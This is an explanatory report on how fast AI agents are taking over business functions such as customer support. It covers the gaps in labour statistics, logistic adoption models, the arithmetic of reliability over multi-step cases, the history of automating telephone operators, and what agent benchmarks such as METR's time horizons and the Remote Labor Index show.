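# Measuring how fast AI agents are taking over whole business functions

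## What it means to hand a business function to AI agents, and how speed is measured

Customer support is the part of a company that deals with customers after they have bought something. Its staff explain bills, reset passwords, arrange refunds and take complaints. Companies are handing more of this work to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step jobs with little direction by using software tools and acting on the results. An AI support agent can read a complaint, look up the order, check the refund rules, pay the money back and write to the customer. Agents also write software, screen job applicants and process invoices. Economists and governments want to know how fast whole business functions like these are moving from people to agents, partly because workers who lose their jobs need time to find others.

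In customer support, the phrase "AI does the work" can overstate AI's role. In many companies, AI only drafts replies or summarises calls, and an employee corrects the draft and sends it. The employee is still responsible for every case, and the company may answer more customers with the same staff.

Salesforce, a US company that sells software for sales and support teams, went much further with its own support desk. By its own account, it first opened its agent to only 10 percent of logged-in users, and the launch team had fewer than 150 conversations to read by hand in the first week. Digital Watch later reported, in *Salesforce cuts 4,000 support jobs as AI handles half of customer queries*, that the agent conducts about half of customer interactions and that the company cut 4,000 support positions in 2025, reducing the support staff from 9,000 to roughly 5,000. Salesforce has not replaced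 the team, because the remaining staff still work in support while the agent takes the routine cases. Replacement would mean that agents settle practically every case and the company keeps at most a few people to set the rules and check the results.

Even the share of cases that an agent handles is hard to measure consistently. Nesterenko (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents in customer support*, found that Salesforce reports its agent's resolution rate for help-site conversations as more than 63 percent on one page and 85 percent on others. Nesterenko works for a firm that sells a competing agent, but the complaint is fair, because companies define a "resolved" conversation differently or not at all. Their records may not distinguish a customer who gave up and closed the chat from one who got a refund.

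### Tasks, functions, substitution and displacement

A *task* is one unit of work, such as answering one query or checking one invoice. A *job* is the bundle of tasks an employer gives one person, and an *occupation* is a class of similar jobs across many employers, such as customer service representative. A *business function* is a standing area of work with its own staff, budget and output. The United Nations' *Manual on the Classification of Business Functions* (2023) describes functions as sets of tasks that a firm must carry out regularly to bring its goods or services to market, whether through its own employees or an outside supplier. Customer support is therefore still a function of the company even if a call centre abroad provides it.

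Definitions of an agent vary in strictness. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) defines an agent as a system that receives a goal instead of a single task, chooses and uses its own tools, tracks its progress over many steps, and delivers finished work without human intervention. Under the last condition, a support system can count as an agent for a refund request but not for a billing dispute that it passes to a person.

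*Exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do, or that researchers observe it doing, whether or not anyone's job changes. In August 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published official exposure groupings in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026). TechInformed reported the bureau's warning that the categories do not separate automation from augmentation and should not be read as forecasts of adoption or worker replacement. *Adoption* is the share of firms, workers or tasks for which AI is in use, and the figure can depend heavily on which of these is counted. If one clerk in a firm of 500 uses a chatbot, a survey may count the whole firm as an adopter, though almost none of its tasks involve AI.

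*Automating use* means that AI does the work in a person's place, and *complementary use* means that it helps a person do it. *Substitution* happens when agents produce output that employees would otherwise have produced. An employer can substitute agents for employees by closing a team, shrinking it or hiring fewer people. *Displacement* is narrower and means that a worker loses a job because the employer automated the work.

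Substitution and displacement often differ. *Transformation in action* describes how Intercom automated 81 percent of its own customer service while queries were increasing, and estimates that the company would otherwise have needed at least 100 more support staff. Intercom sells the agent, so it has a commercial interest in the estimate. If the estimate is roughly right, though, the agent did the work of about a hundred people without displacing anyone, because those people were never hired. The 4,000 figure at Salesforce is a count of positions, not of people who lost their jobs. Digital Watch's account also mentions a rebalancing of headcount and more capacity in sales, so the number of people left out of work may be smaller.

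### From ability to unemployment

Several things have to happen before an agent's skill affects the unemployment rate. Agents become able to do the work, firms adopt them, and managers and employees delegate real cases to them. Hiring slows as firms leave the jobs of departing staff unfilled. Layoffs then shrink teams further. Unemployment rises if the people affected do not find other work.

Different data cover each link. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026) reviews the US federal sources and their gaps. The table combines the main federal sources with the private and research data that cover the early links.

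| Link | Where it can be observed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Agents become able | Benchmark tests, in which researchers score agents on set jobs | Test jobs are not a company's own work |
| Firms adopt | Business Trends and Outlook Survey (Census Bureau, every two weeks) | Yes-or-no answers, with no measure of how much work AI does |
| Work is delegated | Usage records of AI companies; firms' own case records | Mostly private, with differing definitions |
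| Hiring slows | Online job postings (daily); Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (monthly) | Postings miss informal hiring; the survey has industries but no occupations |
| Teams shrink | Employers' payroll reports (monthly); wage records that link workers to employers (four to six months late); layoff notices | Payroll and wage records lack occupations; contractors are largely missing |
| Unemployment moves | Current Population Survey (monthly); unemployment insurance claims (weekly) | Many other causes; people who have stopped looking for work do not count as unemployed |

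Measures near the top of the table tend to move first, which makes them *leading indicators*, while unemployment, at the bottom, is a *lagging indicator*. The early measures are also specific to AI, but they are only distantly related to people's livelihoods. The unemployment rate reflects livelihoods more directly, but it also responds to recessions, hurricanes, and many other things, so a small AI effect is hard to find in it.

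No link leads automatically to the next. A firm can adopt agents and give them little to do. It can also delegate a great deal and keep its staff, because demand is growing or because it gives them other duties. In a Gartner (2026) survey, 85 percent of customer service leaders said they were giving staff other duties. Hiring can also slow for a long time before unemployment moves. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggested in November that AI's effect on the US labour market may be appearing as slower hiring, not rising unemployment.

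The worst gap in the data is between AI adoption and hiring. Beech points out that the Census Bureau runs the adoption survey and keeps the records that link workers to employers, but has not joined the two. Researchers therefore cannot use these data to check whether the firms that adopted AI are the ones that stopped hiring.

### Level, speed and acceleration

The *level* is the share of a function's work that agents do now. *Speed* is the change in that share per year, and *acceleration* is the change in speed. Suppose agents handled 4 percent of an industry's support cases two years ago, 10 percent last year and 20 percent this year. The level is 20 percent, and the speed rose from 6 to 10 percentage points a year, so adoption accelerated. "Half of all customer interactions" is a level, and calculating a speed from it requires an earlier figure counted in the same way.

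New technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve: slowly while few firms have them, fastest around the middle, and slowly again as the last firms follow. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models AI adoption with the usual formula for such a curve, the logistic:

a(t) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − a₀)/a₀) e^(−kt))

Here a(t) is the share of eventual adoption that the technology has reached after t years, a₀ is the share at the start, and k sets the pace. The formula assumes that adoption grows at a yearly rate of k × a × (1 − a). Growth is slow at first because there are few adopters to copy, and slow at the end because few firms are left to adopt.

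A convenient summary of the pace is the *10-to-90 time*, the number of years that adoption takes to go from 10 percent to 90 percent of its final level. To find it, rearrange the formula:

kt = ln(a/(1 − a)) − ln(a₀/(1 − a₀))

When a is 10 percent, a/(1 − a) is 1/9. When a is 90 percent, it is 9. The starting share a₀ enters both times in the same way and cancels, which leaves

10-to-90 time = (ln 9 − ln(1/9))/k = ln(81)/k ≈ 4.4/k

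With k = 0.3 the passage takes 14.6 years, and with k = 1 it takes 4.4 years. Levy Yeyati compares these slow and fast paths, starting both at 10 percent. The slow path reaches 13 percent after one year and 17 percent after two, while the fast one reaches 23 and 45 percent. Both paths end at the same level and displace the same total number of jobs, but workers find the fast one much harder to absorb.

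On an S-curve with constant k, yearly growth in adoption rises until the halfway point, peaks there at k/4 (7.5 percentage points a year for k = 0.3, 25 for k = 1), and then falls. Ever larger yearly increases in the first half of the curve are therefore no sign that AI is spreading faster than earlier expected, which would require a rise in k.

Estimating k is the hard part because the formula uses shares of *eventual* adoption, and nobody knows the eventual level. Suppose agents handle 10 percent of support cases in one year and 20 percent in the next. If they will eventually handle all cases, k is about 0.81 and the 10-to-90 time is 5.4 years. If they will level off at 40 percent, adoption has gone from a quarter to half of its final level, so k is about 1.1, the 10-to-90 time is 4 years, and the fast phase is already half over.

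Published values of k are therefore closer to assumptions than to measurements. Gupta and Kumar use 0.85 for the San Francisco Bay Area, 0.62 for Seattle, Austin and Boston, and 0.48 for New York, which give 10-to-90 times of about 5, 7 and 9 years. They take their outer bounds, 0.25 and roughly 2.1, from two consultancies' figures, and these give times of more than 17 years and about two years.

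Levy Yeyati notes that adoption can be lumpy inside a single firm, and that the smooth curve describes the total over many firms. A company may run a trial for a year and then switch most of its support cases to an agent within a few months. Measuring how fast agents are taking over a function therefore requires data from many companies, each reporting on the same function over several years.

### Why official statistics miss business functions

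No government publishes a measure of how fast AI agents are taking over business functions. Official labour statistics sort workers by occupation and industry, sometimes in fine detail. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, describes ten-year projections for about 800 occupations across about 300 industries. But companies organise their work by function, which is neither an occupation nor an industry.

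*Business Processes and Business Functions* (Brown, 2008), written from inside the Bureau, explained the mismatch. An establishment gets its industry code from the activity that employs the most people, so every job in it, including those in support or accounting, goes under that code. Occupation codes describe the workers but don't reflect how the firm divides its work or decides what to cut. One function can include many occupations and skill levels. An insurer's support desk might employ representatives, supervisors, trainers and a few software staff. If the insurer hands the desk to agents, the official tables will show a small fall in insurance employment and smaller falls in four occupations, mixed with all the other changes among insurers and in those occupations that year.

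Outside contractors also make staffing data harder to interpret. When a bank that buys its support from a call-centre company moves the work to an AI agent, the jobs disappear from the call-centre company's industry and the bank's payroll does not change. When a bank closes its own support desk and hires a call-centre company, it shows the same drop in staff as a bank that installs an agent, although people are still doing the work. Freelancers are even harder to track, because unemployment insurance and wage records cover only people the law classes as employees.

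Statisticians have a scheme for classifying business functions, which the UN Statistical Commission endorsed in March 2022, but countries have used such schemes mostly to study which work firms send to suppliers or abroad. The United States once came closer to measuring job losses by function. From January 2007 the Bureau of Labor Statistics asked employers who had made mass layoffs to name every function the dismissed workers had performed. In a trial in ten states the year before, employers had named 237 functions across 154 layoffs, and according to Brown few of them had trouble with the question. The programme ended in 2013, when automatic federal spending cuts forced the Bureau to save more than $30 million, according to its *Mass Layoffs Summary* (2013).

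Reviving the programme would help with part of the problem. It covered layoffs of at least 50 workers at businesses with 50 or more employees, and it counted the functions those layoffs affected but not how many people had worked in them. A support team that shrank from 60 people to 30 because the company didn't replace people who left would not have appeared in it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* describes suggestions to add occupations to the monthly survey of hires and separations. That would show sooner whether firms are hiring fewer customer service representatives, but not whether the cause was agents, a contractor or a weak year for sales.

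## Why whole functions change later than single tasks

Even perfect data on single tasks would be a poor guide to how fast agents are taking over whole functions. A support case, for example, is a series of steps, and a mistake at any one can spoil the result, so an agent can be good at every step and still get most cases wrong.

### The arithmetic of long cases

Suppose a case needs n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The agent then finishes the case without help with probability pⁿ. For cases of 20 steps this gives:

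| Reliability per step | Cases finished unaided | Cases left for people, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 88 |
| 95% | 36% | 64 |
| 99% | 82% | 18 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 2 |

Between the last two rows, reliability per step rises by less than one percentage point, but the work left for people falls by almost 90 percent. The much larger earlier improvement from 80 to 90 percent per step raises the share of finished cases only from 1 to 12 percent. A company might therefore get little out of several years of better agents and then hand over most of its cases within a year.

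Cases that an agent cannot finish also take extra time, because an employee has to work out what the agent has already done. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* points out that a support desk often cannot sort cases in advance, because a routine call about a bug may reveal a much harder account problem. Suppose an employee needs 10 minutes to handle a case from the start and 12 minutes for one that the agent passes on. If agents finish 12 percent of cases, the company loses time by using them. At 36 percent it saves about a quarter of its staff hours, and at 82 percent it saves more than three quarters.

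The assumption of independence fails in practice because some cases are hard from beginning to end. An agent might make no mistakes in nine cases out of ten and get each step right only half the time in the tenth. Its average reliability per step is still 95 percent, but it finishes about 90 percent of cases instead of 36 percent. Here the handover starts earlier than you would expect from the table and then stalls, because further progress on the easy cases doesn't help with the remaining tenth.

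Agents can also correct some of their own errors. If an agent notices four out of five of its failed steps and tries each of those once more, its reliability per step rises from 95 to 98.8 percent, and the share of finished cases rises from 36 to 79 percent. Getting better at noticing errors can therefore speed up a handover as much as making fewer of them. But a second try does not help if the agent has already paid a refund to the wrong person. The agent in this example also misses about five in six of the remaining errors, so the company can't tell which cases need a person and must either check every case or let some customers get wrong answers.

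### Chained steps and the cost of checking

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) modeled a firm based on the time people spend checking AI's work. The firm can have a person do a step by hand, have AI do it and a person check it, or let AI run several steps in a row, called a chain, and have a person check only the last one. If the output is wrong, the AI starts the chain again. When one check takes t minutes, the expected human time is t divided by the probability that every step succeeds. A 20-step chain therefore needs 2.8 checks per case on average if each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, and 1.2 if each succeeds 99 percent of the time.

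Since one check covers the whole chain, a firm may give AI a step that people do better. In one of the paper's examples, three steps take a person 25, 6 and 8 minutes (the units are arbitrary), and AI succeeds at them 95, 30 and 90 percent of the time. If the firm judges each step separately, it should give AI only the last one, and the work takes 35.4 minutes of human time. If AI does all three steps and the employee checks only the final result, the work takes 15.6 minutes of human time, even though about three in four attempts fail.

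In a two-step example, a firm uses no AI while AI quality is below 0.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the work takes 14 minutes. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, the firm gives AI only the easy step, and the time falls gradually to a little over 10 minutes. Above 0.92, it has AI do both steps in a chain, and the time falls to 4 minutes as quality approaches 1. The last 0.08 of improvement saves more time than the 0.42 before it. Demirer and colleagues call the points at which the firm changes its arrangement *reorganization thresholds*. At 0.92, the hard step passes from the person to AI all at once. Human time does not drop suddenly at a threshold, but each later improvement saves more time than before.

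The order of the steps also matters. In another example, two steps are easy for AI and two are hard. The firm uses no AI if easy and hard steps alternate, but if the two easy steps are adjacent, it has AI do them in sequence. Two functions with the same exposure can therefore change years apart.

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined a US government catalogue of occupational tasks with a 2025 index of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. People gave AI longer runs of consecutive steps than chance would produce, but the average run was only 1.45 steps. Within similar kinds of work, a step was about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to go to AI if the step next to it did. The effect of order was clear in 525 groups of business processes that practitioners had written down in sequence, but it did not appear in the data on occupations, where a language model had to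 supply the order of the tasks. These are correlations from an early period of AI use, and today's agents probably handle longer runs of steps.

In the model, a failed chain is also as likely to succeed on each new attempt as it was on the first. But a complaint that the refund rules do not cover will fail again, so the formula probably understates the human time that hard cases take.

### When the remaining human work holds up the rest

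Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study what happens to a person who keeps part of a job. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which the economist Michael Kremer used in 1993 as an image of production in which one bad part ruins the whole. In the model, the qualities of a worker's tasks multiply. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets it out for a worker who divides h hours equally among n tasks and achieves a quality of a times the hours spent on each:

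output before automation = (ah/n)ⁿ

If machines take over k tasks and do them at quality θ, the worker spreads the same hours over the tasks that are left:

output after automation = θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

In a job with ten tasks, automating one raises output as long as the machine reaches 39 percent of the worker's former quality on it, because the worker does the other nine better. Partial automation can therefore make the worker more valuable and push wages up. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices, which add up individual tasks, overstate displacement in jobs of this kind.

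A firm has more reason to automate a worker's task when few others remain. Imas gives the example of a task that costs $10 million to automate. If the worker still has 19 other tasks, the firm would spend the money and still have to pay the worker. If it is the only task left, automating it saves the whole wage. A reader commenting on the article inferred that such jobs would look safe for years and then disappear almost overnight. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, adds that adoption can happen in jumps, because automating one task changes the return from automating the others, and firms may bring in a whole package of tools at once.

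This account suits some functions better than others. It assumes that doubling the time spent on a task doubles its quality, which is more plausible for a lawyer planning a case than for a clerk resetting passwords. It also describes one person's job, whereas a support desk handles thousands of separate cases. If agents settle a third of those cases and demand does not grow, the company immediately needs fewer people. Bottleneck theories explain why companies are slow to close a function, but a team can shrink long before that, as Salesforce's did.

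Other economists look at how the slowest human step limits output. In Jones and Tonetti's model, every task is essential, so total output stays finite even if some tasks are done in infinite amounts. If agents instantly do the work that took up 90 percent of the working time in a function, output per employee can rise at most tenfold. If 30 percent of the time stays human, the limit is 3.3 times. According to notes from Princeton (2026) on a talk about this work, unlimited productivity in the tasks that software does today would raise US GDP by only about 2 percent. On this view, output grows slowly until agents take over the last human steps.

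The need for practice can add to the delay. In *Workflows and Automation* (Trammell, 2026), workers get better at some tasks by doing related ones, so they keep doing work that a machine could do. Automating the first few of these related tasks has little or no effect on output, and automating the rest has a larger effect.

In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) expect a slow finish instead. When automation depends on data, the human share of tasks eventually declines as a power law of time. If that share were inversely proportional to time, for instance, it would halve between years 5 and 10, again by year 20, and again by year 40. Most of these theories predict little change at first, but they differ on whether the last human work disappears suddenly or lingers for decades.

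### Ninety years to automate the telephone exchange

Machines have completely taken over at least one function, connecting telephone calls. Operators originally did this by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch in 1889, but AT&T, the dominant US telephone company, didn't install its first dial telephones until November 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. By the 1920s AT&T was the country's largest employer, and operators made up about half of its workforce. It converted its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in June 1978.

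Dial service covered 32 percent of AT&T's telephones by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. A logistic curve through those two points has a growth rate k of about 0.12, so going from 10 to 90 percent would take about 38 years. The pace was slow partly because the Great Depression slowed investment. The slowest pace Gupta and Kumar consider for AI agents, a k of 0.25, is about twice as fast.

In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) used company archives, newspapers and census records to find out why AT&T took so long to adopt mechanical switching. Part of the reason was that the technology was not good enough. AT&T's trials in the early 1900s produced no real savings, and its engineers did not start recommending mechanical switching for large cities until 1917. The company had plenty of capital and made its own equipment, so money and expertise were not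 the obstacle.

The larger difficulty was that the rest of the business depended on the operators. They timed calls, wrote the billing tickets and helped callers who did not know a number. Automating the switchboard required new telephones, new directories, sometimes new buildings, different accounting, regulators' approval for price changes, and campaigns to teach customers to dial. The numbering also had to change, because callers in big cities asked for an exchange by name. Engineers printed letters next to the digits on the dial so that customers could dial the first letters of the name.

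In a simple model by Feigenbaum and Gross, a firm saves money by automating a task, but it also gains when connected tasks use the same technology. If that gain is larger than the saving, automating the central task alone loses money, so the firm waits until it can afford to change everything together. A company that puts an agent on its support desk may face a similar choice if its refund approvals and account records are still designed for an employee handling the call.

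Once AT&T had worked out how to replace manual switching, larger markets tended to change over sooner. The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of subscribers, so 45,000 subscribers have more than a billion. Manual switching therefore became very expensive in large cities while it still worked well in small towns. Feigenbaum and Gross found that a city's population explained far more about whether it changed over early than income, unions or the local labour market did.

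Each local telephone exchange changed from manual to mechanical switching abruptly. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) reports that an exchange typically needed two to three years of preparation, after which workers moved the wires to the new equipment in a few minutes. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, and Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, switched in March 1939. The smooth national curve combined hundreds of these local changes, so an operator in Lowell could not have used it to predict when her own exchange would switch.

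Feigenbaum and Gross compared census records from cities of up to 100,000 people before and after they switched. The number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. Telephone companies still needed some operators for long-distance, information and emergency calls, and they tended to keep older, more experienced women.

The researchers followed about 27,000 individual operators from one census to the next. Women usually changed their surnames when they married, so the researchers matched the records using family trees from a genealogy website. They compared operators in cities that switched with operators elsewhere and with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods. Ten years later, operators whose exchanges had switched were less likely to have a job, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. The census comes only once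 a decade, so the study cannot show how long they were out of work at first.

Women who entered the labour market later did better. Their employment rate did not fall, because growth in secretarial and restaurant work made up for the lost operator jobs. Much of the secretarial growth came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. The researchers also found no evidence that local wages settled at a much lower level.

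High turnover may have reduced the harm to operators, up to 40 percent of whom left each year. At that rate, if everyone was equally likely to leave, 64 to 78 percent of an exchange's staff would have left during two to three years of preparation, and the company could fill the gaps with temporary workers. AI agents may take over work in several functions at once, whereas dial telephones did not affect typing or secretarial work. Even in the 1920s and 1930s, the recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and in places that the Depression had hit hard, where fewer employers wanted to hire young women.

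## What benchmark tests show about the growing ability of agents

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score one AI agent after another. Benchmarks play the same role for agents that AT&T's early trials played for mechanical switches. Benchmark scores are the earliest of the leading indicators, and some have moved very quickly over the past year.

### Freelance projects judged against human work

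*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on jobs that people do for pay. Its 240 projects, collected from freelancers on the platform Upwork with some from elsewhere, include games, product designs, architectural plans and data analyses. Each project consists of a brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

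The agent gets the brief and files. Trained evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the agent does at least as well as the professional.

In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 percent, or 6 projects in 240. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which attributes the increase to both better models and stronger supporting software. Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects. In its table, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both score about 21 percent.

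A logistic curve through the October 2025 and November 2026 scores, with a ceiling of 100 percent, has a growth rate (k) of about 3.2 per year and takes about 1.4 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent. Levy Yeyati's fast path for adoption has a k of 1, so ability on this test is growing about three times as fast as AI adoption would on that path.

The projects are a selected sample covering 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that takes time to evaluate, such as improving a website's search ranking, and work that requires talking to the client. The automation rate also counts a $100 project the same as a $10,000 one. The median price is $200, so the cheapest 99 projects cost at most $19,800 together, out of about $144,000 for the whole set. If Fable 5.2 completed those 99, it did 41 percent of the projects but no more than 14 percent of the work by value.

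### The length of tasks that agents can finish

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, rates AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long they take people. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the *50 percent time horizon*, the task length at which an agent succeeds on half its attempts. Agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people.

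METR pays professionals to do each task, typically about four times, and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time. A more able agent has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the horizon h satisfies log₂ h = α/β, which gives

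ln(p/(1 − p)) = β log₂(h/t)

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) pointed out that what agents could do half the time, they could do 80 percent of the time about 14 months later. At the pace of that period, 14 months was two doublings, so the 80 percent horizon was about a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. Putting p = 0.8 and h/t = 4 into the formula gives β = ln 2, and the odds of success become the horizon divided by the length of the task:

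p/(1 − p) = h/t

If that slope still holds, an agent with a 40-hour horizon at 50 percent success would succeed on 80 percent of 10-hour tasks, but on 99 percent only of tasks that take about 24 minutes. Its horizon would have to double 6.6 times for it to succeed on 99 percent of 40-hour tasks. These figures are rough because METR does not publish 99 percent horizons, which would take many more very short tasks to measure.

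In the latest measurement, which METR published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), AI agents could do tasks that take a person about forty hours. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks that models can do doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues had earlier found that it had doubled every seven months since 2019.

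| Model | Estimate published | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | about 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The individual horizons are much less certain than the table suggests. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR had few tasks that long, and Opus 4.6 solved 98 percent of the 82 shortest tasks, according to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, so those tasks no longer helped to tell strong agents apart. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. The new test has longer tasks, but having several experts spend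 weeks on each one is expensive, and most of its human times are estimates.

The rate at which agents improve is easier to estimate than their level of ability. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler varied how METR handles uncertain human completion times. The time horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. However, each doubling does not represent the same gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one, while difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

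METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Someone new to a company could do them, whereas much real work depends on knowing the company's customers and past decisions. In an older experiment, METR (2025) had an agent fix problems in real software projects. Its fixes passed the automatic tests on 38 percent of the problems, but when researchers reviewed 15 of its attempts by hand, none was good enough to use without changes.

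Today's agents are far better than that one, but judgment remains a weak point. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new evaluations for its researchers, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

### Office work, simulated companies and real shops

In the same month that the best agent scored 2.5 percent on freelance projects, OpenAI researchers reported that the best models were approaching professionals' quality on another test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), and that scores were rising roughly in a straight line. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created the tasks from their own work, covering 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. The score depends on how the AI's work compares with a professional's.

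Much of the difference between the two results comes from the size and type of the jobs. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as ones that many professions share, such as writing, web research and administration, while their own projects require finished products in many file formats. A model may therefore write a good report for an architect long before it can produce the building plans.

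Tau-bench, which Yao and colleagues published in 2024, tests agents on customer service. A language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline. The agent has to follow the company's rules while it looks up and changes orders or bookings, and a program checks whether the records are correct at the end. The best agents of the time solved fewer than half the tasks. On the shop tasks, their chance of solving the same task eight times in a row was below 25 percent.

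*TheAgentCompany* (Xu and colleagues, 2024) simulates a small software firm, with AI-played colleagues and internal websites. Its 175 tasks include programming, finance and personnel work, and the best agent in the first results completed 24 percent of them. In 2025, Anthropic let Claude run a real business, a small shop in its San Francisco office, for about a month. Claude found suppliers and dealt with customers, but it sold some goods below cost and the shop lost money.

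Agents have improved greatly since those early results, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The shop's design is still useful because profit over a month depends on every part of the work, including parts nobody thought to list as tasks. It therefore imitates a business function more closely than any list of separate tasks does.

### Getting the answer right every time

An agent that handles thousands of support cases has to be right consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 136 sets of four closely related questions. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used the results to calculate its chance of answering all four questions in a set correctly four times each,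 or 16 correct answers in a row.

The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they got every answer right in only 85.8 percent of the sets of 16 answers. Across all 18 models, including smaller, faster ones, the gap between the share of sets with at least one right answer and the share with all 16 right ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. A company that picks a smaller model to save money may therefore get one that can do the work, but not reliably.

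If errors were random, a model that is right 97 percent of the time would give 16 correct answers in a row only 61 percent of the time. The actual figure was 85.8 percent, which means that errors cluster on particular questions. Images accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. METR found similar clustering on longer work. Of the tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. When errors cluster this way, a handover can start early and then stall on the hard cases.

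The exam probably exaggerates how often models fail at ordinary work, since Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had gotten wrong. People working with pen and paper got 90.8 percent of the original questions right, which is worse than the best models did on a single try. But the exam consists of single questions answered without tools, and an agent handling a support case has many more chances to go wrong.

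### Crashing waves or rising tides

METR's steep curve implies that each improvement moves a narrow range of tasks from almost certain failure to almost certain success. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) calls this pattern a crashing wave, because workers whose tasks fall in that range would have little warning. In a rising tide, AI gets better at short and long tasks together, and people can see the change coming.

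To find out which pattern fits ordinary work, the researchers took more than 6,000 tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations. Forty-one language models produced answers, and people with experience in the relevant job rated the answers from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits.

On average, the models met that standard 60 percent of the time. Making a task ten times as long lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points, whereas under the METR formula above it would lower a 60 percent success rate to 13 percent. Newer models also improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks, so the study found a rising tide.

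The curve is flat, meaning that task length hardly affects success, so the same progress can look either very fast or fairly slow. The length of task that models can do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, a 22-fold increase in a year. The success rate rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. On such a flat curve, even a small rise in the success rate corresponds to a huge increase in task length.

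Mertens and colleagues estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, and they project success rates of 88 to 97 percent by 2030. At that pace, the failure rate would take 11 to 14 years to fall from about 30 percent, its level in late 2025, to 1 percent. They consider their projection an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. But their data end in the third quarter of 2025, before the jump on the Remote Labor Index, so progress may already be faster than they assumed.

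The study is the broadest evidence on the question, though it covers text answers to separate tasks, not agents working through a whole case. Gradual improvement on tasks can still lead to a sudden jump in what agents can do across a whole function, because a slight gain in reliability on each step can greatly increase the share of long cases an agent finishes. The success rate in the study was 49.8 percent for legal tasks and 69 percent for installation and repair tasks, so the jump may also come at different times in different functions.

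### From a higher score to fewer staff hours

AI companies have begun to report how well agents do their employees' work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, summarises figures that OpenAI published in November. Agents handled 79 percent of checks on models in training and 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours. They failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Because results vary this much within one company, no single score can describe a function that mixes such tasks.

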